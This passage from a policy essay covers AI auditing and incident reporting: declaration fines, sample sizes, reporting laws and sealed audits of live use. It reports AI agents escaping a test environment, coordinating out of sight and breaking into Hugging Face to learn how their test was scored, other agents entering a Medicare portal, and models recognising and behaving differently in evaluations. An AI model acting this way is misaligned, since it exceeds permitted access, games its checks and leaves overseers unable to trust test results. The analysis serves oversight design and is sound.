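| Weight of the fine | Average share of use misdeclared | Chance that a non-compliant deployment passes |
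|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 0.457 |
| 1 | 33.0% | 0.342 |
| 2 | 14.6% | 0.150 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.0116 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.0021 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.0020 |

Honest declarations would have given a chance of 0.002, so a fine with a weight of 10 removed almost all of the benefit of lying, and a heavier fine achieved almost nothing more.

But the audit also rejected most compliant deployments. DeVadoss's averages imply that only about 13% of them would have passed if everyone had declared honestly. To be 97.5% sure that the failure rate is below 5%, an auditor must find a rate of 2.75% or less in 400 samples, and most compliant deployments were probably too close to the limit to pass. The fine therefore helps meet Singh and colleagues' obedience condition, but with samples of this size, their feasibility condition is still far from met.

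### Why a fine cannot buy complete honesty

A small lie is profitable under this scoring rule because the fine grows with the square of the lie, while the benefit grows roughly in proportion to it. Suppose passing is worth $10 million, λ is $100 million, and there are two settings. Each percentage point of use that the deployer falsely declares as belonging to the easier setting raises its chance of passing by two percentage points, which is worth $200,000. Misdeclaring one point adds only 2 × $100 million × 0.01² = $20,000 to the fine. At ten points, the gain and the extra fine are both $2 million. The most profitable lie is five points, which gains $1 million and adds $500,000 to the fine.

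Doubling the weight of the fine reduces the most profitable lie to 2.5 points. No finite weight reduces it to zero as long as a small change in the declaration improves the chance of passing. In the simulation, 88% of deployers declared honestly at a weight of 10, but they could choose only from a fixed list of exaggerations, and the smallest was sometimes too large to be worthwhile. Even with this limited choice, one deployment would have needed a weight of 939 for honesty to be the best option.

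A regulator can tolerate some false declarations if they hide little failure. With 0.9% of use misdeclared and an 11-point range of failure rates, the average deployer in the simulation could hide no more than about 0.1 points of failure. It makes more sense to set the fine according to how much hidden failure is tolerable than to try to eliminate false declarations.

### Who can see the traffic?

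The fine depends on someone other than the deployer being able to observe how the model is used. deVadoss suggests cloud companies and app stores, which keep logs. But hosts often don't know what their customers' traffic is for, and private copies of a model may leave no central log.

The scheme is also somewhat circular. If a regulator can reliably sort traffic into settings, it already knows the mix of uses and could draw its audit sample from that traffic. deVadoss also proposes this, using a sealed random sample from live use that the system cannot distinguish from other requests. A declaration is most useful before launch, when there is no traffic to sample and the regulator must decide whether to let the deployer begin.

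An audit can also miss risks when the settings are too broad. A deployer could truthfully declare that 10% of its traffic consists of health questions, and the audit could use questions about colds while the actual users ask about overdoses. Because the declared share is correct, the scoring rule would impose no extra fine. Narrower settings would help, but the guarantee weakens as the number of settings grows, and someone would have to sort every request into a setting.

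Use may also change after the audit for reasons the deployer could not foresee. If a counselling charity recommends an app, the share of the app's users who are in crisis may rise within days, and the deployer would be penalised for a declaration that was honest at the time. deVadoss leaves open the harder case in which the system's own behaviour changes who uses it. Attackers who adapt to the safeguards would be one example.

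The system itself may change too. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested models from several companies for bias in decisions about investing in start-ups. A year after the September 2025 audit, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias, including a preference for founders from elite universities that had shrunk by about a fifth. Companies gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes. An audit of one fixed version, as deVadoss recommends, would therefore need repeating whenever the developer changed the model, and the deployer might not know about the change.

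His paper is also a single-author preprint, and all its evidence is synthetic. He didn't test any language model or real deployment. He designed the simulations after drafting the propositions and says the simulations don't independently test them. The bounds follow mathematically if their assumptions hold, but nobody yet knows how large a fine real companies would need, or whether a cloud company could sort its traffic accurately enough to justify one.

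### The cost of protecting small groups

Even an honest declaration doesn't protect a small group if the standard applies only to the overall failure rate. In another of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 15% of the time for one group and 2% of the time for everyone else, and the limit is 5%. If the group makes up 1% of use, the overall rate is 2.13%. An audit of 400 samples passes this system with a probability of 0.849, although the failure rate for the group is three times the limit. An audit of 1,600 samples is almost certain to pass it, because a larger sample measures the overall rate more precisely and that rate is below the limit.

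To protect a group, the regulator has to certify it separately. If the group's true failure rate is only 2%, the regulator needs to test 312 of its requests to have an 80% chance of certifying it. If the group makes up 1% of use, an ordinary random sample needs about 31,200 requests to include that many from the group.

| Group's share of use | Overall failure rate | Chance that a 400-sample audit passes the system | Total sample needed to certify the group |
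|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 0.849 | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 0.628 | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 0.330 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 0.042 | 1,560 |

A 400-sample audit would include about four requests from the smallest group. If the system handled all four correctly, the auditor could conclude, at the same level of confidence, only that its failure rate for the group was below about 60%. To show that the rate was below 5%, the auditor would need at least 72 requests from the group, all handled correctly.

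The auditor needs far fewer requests if it can find members of the group directly, because 312 of their requests are then enough. Finding them may be easy for a group defined by language or region, but it is much harder for people in crisis, who may not say so. If they make up 0.15% of users, as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning, a random sample would need about 208,000 users to include 312 of them. The company could use its classifiers to find them faster, but the sample would then leave out people the classifiers miss, and the company's safeguards may also be failing those people.

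Protecting several groups requires an even larger sample from each. An auditor who tests 20 groups, each at the usual confidence level, has many more chances to certify a failing group by luck, so the auditor must apply a stricter test to every group, and a stricter test needs more data. The regulator also has to name the groups before the audit, since a company that could choose them afterwards would choose the ones it had served well.

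Fairness testing has the same limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that a group with only a few samples may yield no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity looks. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved rather than safe. An auditor could collect more data or combine similar groups. If the group is still too small and there is reason to suspect harm, the paper recommends using other evidence, such as how the system reaches its decisions, which features it uses and what the company's records show about its practice.

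For a chatbot, that might mean checking how it handles invented conversations with people in crisis, and how quickly staff follow up on the real conversations that its safety systems flag. An outcome standard was supposed to make such checks on a company's steps unnecessary, but a regulator will probably need them for groups this small.

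## What must developers report, and what have reporting duties missed?

An audit of a few thousand conversations will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million. A regulator can learn of such failures by requiring developers to send it incident reports, which are notices of harmful or dangerous events. The regulator then needs no access to the developer's logs, but it depends on the developer to notice the event and report it, even if the report could lead to a lawsuit.

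### Four sets of rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
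- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which the Act does not. Developers have two days to report disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms, counted from when they become aware of their model's involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A developer with inadequate safeguards can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

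California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
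- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but allows less time.

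The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, keeps the four categories but no longer requires a death or injury for the first and third. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even one that did no damage. The deadline would run from when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, so the developer could not wait until it was certain.

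| Rules | Deadline | Recipient | Largest penalty | What the report covers about use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Chain of events, inputs involved, safeguards that failed |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Whether the incident involved internal use |
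| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much as in California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce; the police in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation per day | Whether the incident involved internal use, plus anything regulations add |

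American reports would therefore contain little about the conditions in which a model failed. As Counsel Stack reproduces California's requirements, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could supply all of this without describing who was using the model or for what purpose. The European code requires more, including patterns the developer has noticed in its monitoring, such as near misses. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary add to the required contents by regulation, so officials could ask for the mix of uses without another vote in Congress.

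The bill grew out of an earlier draft that took many of its safety provisions from state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, introduced it on 23 July and hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

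The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

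A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in a closed environment, and they got out of it.

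After a short investigation at OpenAI's offices, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

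Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the reporting deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, until 25 July under the European code's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and until 4 August in California.

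But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) state in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in triggered no mandatory report under California's SB 53 because the law defines critical incidents so narrowly. The categories for weights and loss of control require death or injury, and the break-in caused no known death or injury. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe.

The deception category is harder to rule out. Although Goyal and colleagues describe SB 53 as covering model behaviour outside an evaluation, its exception applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. Someone would still have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer decides first, and the state may never learn that these questions arose.

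Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The writer is not a lawyer, and the bill doesn't define the phrase, but it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had control of 700 agents attacking another company.

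The same breadth could also lead developers to report too much. An agent that deletes a file after its user tells it to stop is arguably out of control too. Because failing to report can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, a cautious developer might report every such case, and officials would have to search those reports for serious incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a developer is still testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told journalists the Act does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. The official's view fits the exemption's purpose,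 since there is little reason to protect a test that damages someone else's systems. But the agents were still carrying out the test when they broke in, and a court might hold that the exemption covers the whole test.

Even so, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The legal dispute would matter more if the Commission tried to fine a developer for failing to report.

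### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government months later.

The delay alone doesn't show whether OpenAI would have missed a deadline under the four sets of rules, because the time limits start only when the developer learns of an incident. If OpenAI knew of the access early and waited, it would have exceeded every time limit in the table for an incident that qualified, but it may have met them if it took months to find out. The rules don't penalise slow detection, though it would have left Australian officials just as uninformed as slow reporting.

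None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's law would probably not have applied, because it covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report to Washington, where the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The annual report to Congress, which would start in 2028, would contain only anonymised totals. An American official could decide to warn the Australian government, but the bill doesn't require it.

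Australia's data-breach law requires the body that holds the personal records, here a government agency, to notify people of a breach, but the agency can't report a breach it doesn't know about. Requiring developers to tell the owner of any system their models had entered without permission would fill this gap, and the owner could then check what the models had seen or changed. Such a rule would also have helped in Anthropic's case. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

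### What the Commission learned by asking

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which may be more reliable because his firm represents some of the companies the office supervises.

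One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. Constantin cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

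The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had seen individual reports but lacked an overall view, so it asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the questions also covered how the two companies had changed their safety practices and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

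Virkkunen also said the Commission has limited visibility partly because the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A stricter reporting deadline would not fix this. The AI Office also has channels that don't rely on the developer. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would allow the same. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause. A report from Hugging Face could therefore have reached officials first, though it might not have identified who was responsible.

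If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, and later impose fines or order a model off the market. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission uses these powers. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including figures for computing power and test results.

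### Why silence doesn't give a developer away

In theory, developers might disclose their risks even if no law required it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why customers can treat silence as bad news.

Suppose every developer knows its own safety score and can prove it, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If every developer stays silent, customers assume an average score of 50, so every developer with a higher score publishes it. Those still silent then average 25, so developers with scores above 25 publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above zero has published.

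The argument fails if a developer can plausibly not know its score. Ronald Dye added this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Let u be the share of developers that don't know their scores and can't prove that they don't. Customers can no longer tell whether a silent developer is hiding something or is merely ignorant, so they assume a score somewhere between the two cases. A developer that knows its score will stay silent if it is below

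100 × √u / (1 + √u)

If only 1% of developers are ignorant, those with scores below about 9 can hide among them, and that threshold rises to 33 if 25% are ignorant. Virkkunen's remark suggests that ignorance is quite common in frontier AI, so a developer's silence about incidents reveals little.

### Whether it pays to report

A legal duty gives developers a financial reason to report an incident only if they expect hiding it to cost more. Suppose a report will cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer hides the incident, there is a 10% chance that someone else will reveal it, and the developer will then pay the same $20 million plus a penalty for its silence. The penalty has to exceed $180 million before reporting is cheaper on average.

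California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too low to deter hiding, which would cost the developer only $2.1 million on average. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would reach $180 million after about six months without a report, if a court imposed the maximum for each day. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, which would be enough if the Commission were willing to impose it.

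The chance of exposure matters as much as the fine. If the chance is 90%, a fine of just over $2.2 million is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Small fines will therefore produce reports mainly of incidents that outsiders would probably have discovered anyway, such as a break-in that the targeted company itself makes public.

A regulator can also encourage developers to report their own breaches by reducing the fine for those that do. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that the reduced fine need only be slightly less than what violators would expect to pay if they kept quiet. Suppose a breach of a safety rule carries a $50 million fine and the regulator catches one in ten breaches. A developer that hides its breach expects to pay $5 million, so it will admit the breach if the fine for doing so is $4.9 million. Breaking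 the rule remains almost as expensive as before, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating developers that have come forward.

American aviation has used a version of this for decades. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. None of the four sets of AI rules specifies such a discount. A discount on fines also wouldn't protect a developer from private lawsuits, which may cost it more. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using incident reports as evidence, but victims would then lose information they may have no other way to get.

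### Whether it pays to look

Both calculations assume that the developer already knows about the incident. As with lawsuits, the developer might do better not to find out. Suppose it can expect one reportable incident a year, and exposure again costs $20 million. Outsiders will reveal the incident 10% of the time, so without monitoring the developer expects to lose $2 million. Good monitoring would detect 80% of incidents, and the developer would have to report them all. Its expected loss would rise to $16.4 million, plus the cost of monitoring.

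The phrase "reasonable belief" in the FRONTIER Act only partly solves this problem. It would stop developers from delaying a report until worrying evidence became conclusive, but it gives those without evidence no reason to look for any.

The law therefore needs a separate duty to monitor for incidents, with its own penalty. In this example, the penalty for failing to monitor would have to exceed $14.4 million plus the cost of monitoring. This duty regulates process, but it is easier to enforce than the reporting duty because a regulator can check whether a developer has a monitoring system without knowing which incidents the developer has missed. The European code already commits its signatories to monitor their models in use and to have methods for identifying serious incidents. The Commission's August requests about monitoring may therefore be more useful than its November request for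 a count.

### Why counts need denominators

American road-safety officials have already faced incident counts that are hard to compare. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. Its first summaries, published a year later, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90. They also listed 130 crashes involving vehicles designed to drive themselves, including 62 from Waymo and 23 from Cruise.

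NHTSA warned that it had no data on how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they had travelled, so these figures don't show that Teslas were more dangerous than Hondas, or Waymo's vehicles more dangerous than Cruise's. If one company has 62 crashes in ten million miles and another has 23 in one million, the second company's crash rate is almost four times the first's.

The companies also differed in how many crashes they knew about. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so Tesla's better monitoring made its record look worse.

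Crash reports are much more informative when combined with mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* that Waymo's driverless cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Outside checks are important because the researchers worked for Waymo, and a crash count alone would not have given outsiders a rate to check. The comparison also depended on matching the places where the cars drove, because a mile of city traffic is riskier than a mile of empty motorway.

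A report can also omit the most important fact. In October 2023 a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Officials could confirm the omission because the crash was on video and the victim survived. A developer's short statement about a chatbot conversation would be much harder to check.

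The number of incidents reported for a frontier model depends on how much people use it, how often it fails and what share of its failures the developer notices. Suppose developer A detects half of its failures and reports 100 incidents from a billion conversations, while developer B detects a tenth and reports 40 from 200 million. B's model would have failed ten times as often per conversation, even though B reported fewer incidents.

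| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Share of failures detected | 50% | 10% |
| Actual failures | 200 | 400 |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Failures per million conversations | 0.2 | 2 |

Developer A reports more than twice as many incidents, but B's model fails ten times as often. To compare the failure rates, a regulator would need the number of conversations, preferably for each setting, and an estimate of the share of failures that each developer misses. An auditor could estimate that share by searching a random sample of conversations and counting the failures that the developer had missed. None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to report volume of use alongside incidents.

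### When fewer failures cost more

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show what happens when a company stops using a model. People may then have to do the work, and they also cost money and make mistakes. deVadoss shows that if a measure counts only the system's failures, withdrawing a system that fails more often than its human substitute always scores better than keeping it, however expensive the substitute is.

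Let p₁ be the system's failure rate, p_f the human failure rate, and f the extra cost of having a person do one task, measured as a fraction of the cost of one failure. Withdrawal prevents p₁ − p_f failures per task and costs f. It is therefore worthwhile only if

f < p₁ − p_f

If the system fails on 20% of tasks and people fail on 1%, withdrawing the system is worthwhile as long as the extra cost per task is less than 19% of the cost of a failure.

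deVadoss simulated 2,000 runs of 2,000 tasks each. Halfway through each run, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20%. In one arrangement the system carried on regardless. In the other, a monitor gave an alarm after 55 further tasks on average, and people took over. If a failure costs $100, the average results per run were as follows:

| Extra cost of a person per task | Failures if the system continues | Failures if people take over | Total cost if the system continues | Total cost if people take over |
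|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 219.9 | 40.6 | $21,990 | $4,060 |
| $15 | 219.9 | 40.6 | $21,990 | $18,220 |
| $20 | 219.9 | 40.6 | $21,990 | $22,940 |
| $30 | 219.9 | 40.6 | $21,990 | $32,390 |

A regulator that saw only the failures would record the same improvement in every row. When the failure rate rose to only 8%, withdrawal stopped being worthwhile at about $7 per task. deVadoss therefore wants incident records to include how often people had to take over and what that cost.

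These results come from a simulation in which every failure does the same harm. That simplification is reasonable for misspelled names in British social workers' case notes, where writing every note by hand might well cost more than correcting the errors, but it is a poor one for conversations about suicide, where a failure may end in a death. Paying a trained person to take over costs very little compared with that harm, so withdrawal will usually be right even at a low failure rate.

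The calculation also assumes that somebody else takes over when the chatbot stops. A developer could reduce its incident count by making its chatbot end any conversation that mentions suicide, but some users would then have nobody to talk to. Any harm that followed would happen after the conversation ended, so it would probably never appear in an incident report.

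## How can an audit measure behaviour in use rather than in tests?

Incident reports leave out failures that the developer missed or hid. To find those, someone else has to audit the model's behaviour. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims by someone entitled to see more than the public. Most auditors write their own requests, send them to the model and count the bad answers.

The count can mislead because the auditor's requests differ from those of real users. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to know whether results generalise to other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that this gets harder when evaluators move from a single model to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

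An auditor who knew the actual mix of ways people use a model could write more realistic test requests. That would not help if the model, or the company behind it, behaved differently during a test. Car regulators faced this problem with Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research body, Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and hills in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage health, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Two of the cars also took the official test on rollers in a state laboratory, and both passed easily, at 0.022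 and 0.016 grams. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The study did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

Some gap between laboratory and road emissions is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by a three- or fourfold difference. The first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory figure on the road, although it had no fault codes and its engine was already warm, which should have lowered its emissions. The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hills, so a single bad route would have been weak evidence of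 cheating.

Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

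A more precise laboratory test would only have confirmed the low figure, so regulators needed to measure the cars in conditions that the software would not identify as a test. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks, and European regulators began to phase in road tests in 2017. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before road testing began. It found suspicious emissions, which it treats as a sign of probable cheating, in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages.

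The comparison with AI is imperfect, because someone at Volkswagen had to write the software. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it, and a fine for cheating would not deter this behaviour.

### Whether models recognise a test

Frontier models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench*. Their benchmark measures how reliably a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use and how easy each test is to recognise. An auditor could use it to drop the tests that models recognise most easily.

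*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models for signs that they recognise tests. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. In every model, a simple detector that read one layer's numbers could separate test prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC here is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result shows that the layers contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but it doesn't show that the models act on that information. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model too often stated that it was being tested.

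*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, argues that whether a model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently should be measured separately. It recommends that anyone who makes a safety claim from a benchmark say which of the two they measured. Its experiments also raised and lowered the signal of recognition inside models. An auditor with the same access to a model's internals could lower that signal and see whether the model's answers got worse.

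People in the field disagree about how worrying this is. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to serve any goal beyond the task itself. This is reassuring about long-term scheming, but a model can inflate an audit's result without any long-term goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to find out how their test was scored.

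### A sealed sample of live use

In the paper that proposed fines for misdeclared uses, deVadoss also designs an audit that a system cannot recognise, because the auditor never sends it a test. It works as follows:

1. The deployer fixes a version of its system, and the auditor decides to examine, say, 400 of its next 100,000 requests.
2. The auditor picks the 400 positions at random and keeps the list secret, but publishes a code computed from the list and a secret key. The code doesn't reveal the list, and no other list would match it.
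3. The system answers all 100,000 requests as usual.
4. Independent judges decide which of the 400 answers were failures.
5. The auditor publishes the list and the key, so that anyone can check them against the code.

The system cannot treat the sampled requests better than the rest because the selection is secret, and the published code prevents the auditor from choosing more convenient conversations after seeing the answers.

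To compare this with an ordinary test, let p be the failure rate in use, d the share of test requests that the system recognises, and ε the proportion by which recognition reduces its failures. The ordinary test then measures a failure rate of

p × (1 − d × ε)

deVadoss sets ε at 0.6. A system that fails 6% of the time in use, and recognises every test request, therefore fails only 2.4% of the test. If the limit is 5% and a system passes with at most 11 failures in 400, its chances are as follows:

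| Failure rate in use | Sealed audit | Ordinary test, half of requests recognised | Ordinary test, all requests recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.743 |
| 8% | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

A larger ordinary test would make matters worse for the 6% system, because it would measure the false 2.4% more precisely.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed value of ε. If recognition cut failures by only 20%, the 6% system would pass the ordinary test about 3% of the time even if it recognised every request. Evidence that models recognise tests is therefore not enough to show that audits are badly wrong. Showing that also requires measuring how much the models' behaviour changes, and comparing a sealed sample with an ordinary test of the same system would be a direct way to do it.

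The sealed sample can also be used to grade evaluators. Suppose one evaluator predicts the true failure rate of 6%, while another relies on the ordinary test and predicts 2.4%. deVadoss would score each by the squared difference between its prediction and each outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. On 400 sealed outcomes, the first evaluator would get the better score about 95% of the time.

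### What a sealed audit needs in practice

deVadoss says plainly that a company which controls the judging can corrupt the result. Honest judges can spoil it too. If they miss half of all failures, the 6% system appears to fail 3% of the time and passes about 46% of sealed audits. If they wrongly mark 2% of good answers as failures, a system with a true failure rate of 2% appears to fail nearly 4% of the time, and its chance of passing drops from about 89% to 13%. His simulations leave out errors by judges, which could matter as much as recognition does.

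The judges also have to read private conversations. Reading 400 of them is much less intrusive than opening all the logs, and judges could work on the company's premises without taking copies. But these users would not have volunteered, and some would have been discussing an illness or a divorce. Letting people opt out would protect them, but the sample would no longer be random. Suppose customers responsible for 10% of use refuse, as Anthropic's "zero retention" customers might, and the system fails 3% of the time for everyone else. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. A regulator that wanted a narrower range would need the power to include those customers, or some other evidence about them.

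Even with full access, judges may not be able to tell from a transcript whether anyone was harmed, since most harm happens after the conversation ends. A sealed audit therefore measures errors that a judge can recognise, and the regulator still has to estimate how often those errors hurt someone. deVadoss suggests that the first real trial use software agents, because a program can check whether they completed the task. That is a sensible start, but conversations about suicide will be much harder to judge than code.

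Another limit of sealing is that it hides only which requests the auditor will examine. The company still knows that an audit is under way and could assign more staff to watch for misuse until it ends. The obvious remedy is to sample requests throughout the life of the certificate, so that the company has to watch carefully for misuse all year to do well in the audit.

Finally, a sealed audit needs a system that people already use, so it can't inform the decision to launch. It also can't show whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because a small sample, as with a pilot release, would almost certainly contain no such attempt. Auditors still have to stage tests for dangers of that kind, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

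### Why repeated certification lets failing systems through

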